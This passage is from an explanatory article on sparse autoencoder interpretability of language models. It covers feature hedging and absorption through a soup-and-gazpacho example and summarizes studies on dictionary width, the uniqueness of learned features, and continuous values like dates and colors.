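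Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso call this mixing feature hedging (*Feature Hedging*, 2025). When they trained a one-feature SAE on artificial data with these proportions, it mixed in the narrower concept at about a quarter of the weight of the general one, matching the calculation. When two concepts tended to occur apart, the SAE subtracted some of one from the other, so the feature would be weaker on texts that contained both.

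If the SAE has room for two features, the pressure to keep few features active creates the opposite error. The SAE can learn (1, 0) for soup and the combined direction (0.71, 0.71) for gazpacho soup. One active feature with a strength of 1.41 reproduces the activation for a gazpacho text, whereas separate features for soup and gazpacho would need a total strength of 2. The soup feature therefore does not activate on gazpacho texts, and researchers say the narrower feature has absorbed it.

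| Text | One feature: soup | Two features: soup | Two features: gazpacho |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minestrone | 0.97 | 1 | 0 |
| Gazpacho | 1.20 | 0 | 1.41 |

A search for the texts with the highest soup strengths would put gazpacho first with the narrow dictionary and last with the wide one.

Absorption can also be partial. If the amount of soup in a gazpacho text is 1.3 instead of 1, the activation is (1.3, 1). The combined feature still supplies (1, 1), so the soup feature adds only the remaining 0.3. On a minestrone text with the same amount of soup, its strength would be 1.3. If the amount in the gazpacho text is 0.8, the soup feature drops to zero, because the combined feature already supplies 1. A low strength on the soup feature could therefore mean a little soup, or a lot of soup in a text about gazpacho.

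Chanin and colleagues explain that a wider dictionary makes absorption worse and a narrower one makes hedging worse, so no width removes both. To measure hedging in Gemma 2 2B, they added 64 new features to trained SAEs and continued training. Without hedging, the directions of the old features shouldn't move towards the new ones. They moved more than chance would explain at every width from 128 to 65,536 features, and much more at widths of 4,096 or less.

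### Which strengths are determined by the activations

A wrong dictionary might matter less if a larger SAE eventually found the right one. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) derives when this should happen. It assumes that every activation is a sum of a few features from a large fixed set, with non-negative strengths. If the features occur in varied enough combinations, any dictionary of the same size that reproduces every activation exactly, with the same limit on how many features can be active at once, must have the same directions and strengths. A smaller dictionary can reproduce every activation exactly only by using at least twice as many features on some texts.

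The condition of varied combinations fails for soup and gazpacho, because gazpacho never occurs without soup. Peng and colleagues show that other dictionaries then fit equally well. For example, a dictionary could keep (1, 0) for soup and use (−0.5, 1) for gazpacho. The activation (1.3, 1) is then 1.8 times the soup direction plus 1 times the gazpacho direction. Both dictionaries use two features, make no error and agree on which features are active, but the soup strength is 1.8 in this dictionary and 1.3 in the original. When one concept implies another, the activations can determine whether the general concept is present but not how strong it is.

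Their experiments used two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features and compared features by the correlation between their strengths across texts. In the 4,096-feature SAEs, about 60% of features for Google's model and about 66% for Nvidia's had a counterpart in every larger SAE, with a correlation of at least 0.7. Two features with a correlation of 0.7 share only about half of their variation, so the pattern of strong and weak activations could still differ substantially between SAEs.

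General concepts sometimes disappeared and came back as the SAEs grew. With 512 features, one feature recognized 88% to 100% of the words beginning with each of "ah", "ab", "ap" and "as". With 2,048 features, the closest match still recognized the "ah" words but only 24% to 39% of each other group, because separate features had absorbed the rest. With 131,072, a single feature again recognized at least 93% of each group. The dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many active features per text as the largest ones, so a strict limit on active features seems to cause much of this absorption.

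### One value from several strengths

A continuous value such as a date may not correspond to any single feature's strength. Similarly, each counting feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku covers only part of the line. Peng and colleagues gave Google's embedding model the 366 days of the year as text, such as "February 29", and picked out 12 features related to months. For each day, they kept only the strengths of these features, not their directions. The main directions of variation among the strengths reproduced the curved arrangement of days in the original embeddings. The strengths of eight color features likewise reproduced the arrangement of 374 strongly saturated colors, which the model received as hexadecimal codes.

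The feature directions can't be responsible for these shapes, because the analysis never used them. Peng and colleagues conclude that a curve in activation space is compatible with one-dimensional features, because features that are active together in a regular pattern can produce one. They chose the features and the range of colors by inspection, so the result is an illustration and doesn't show how often this works. They also didn't test whether the model reads dates from these strengths.

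A single feature's strength is as ambiguous here as a single projection from the circle of weekdays. The February feature could double in strength because the date was closer to February or because the text emphasized the date more.
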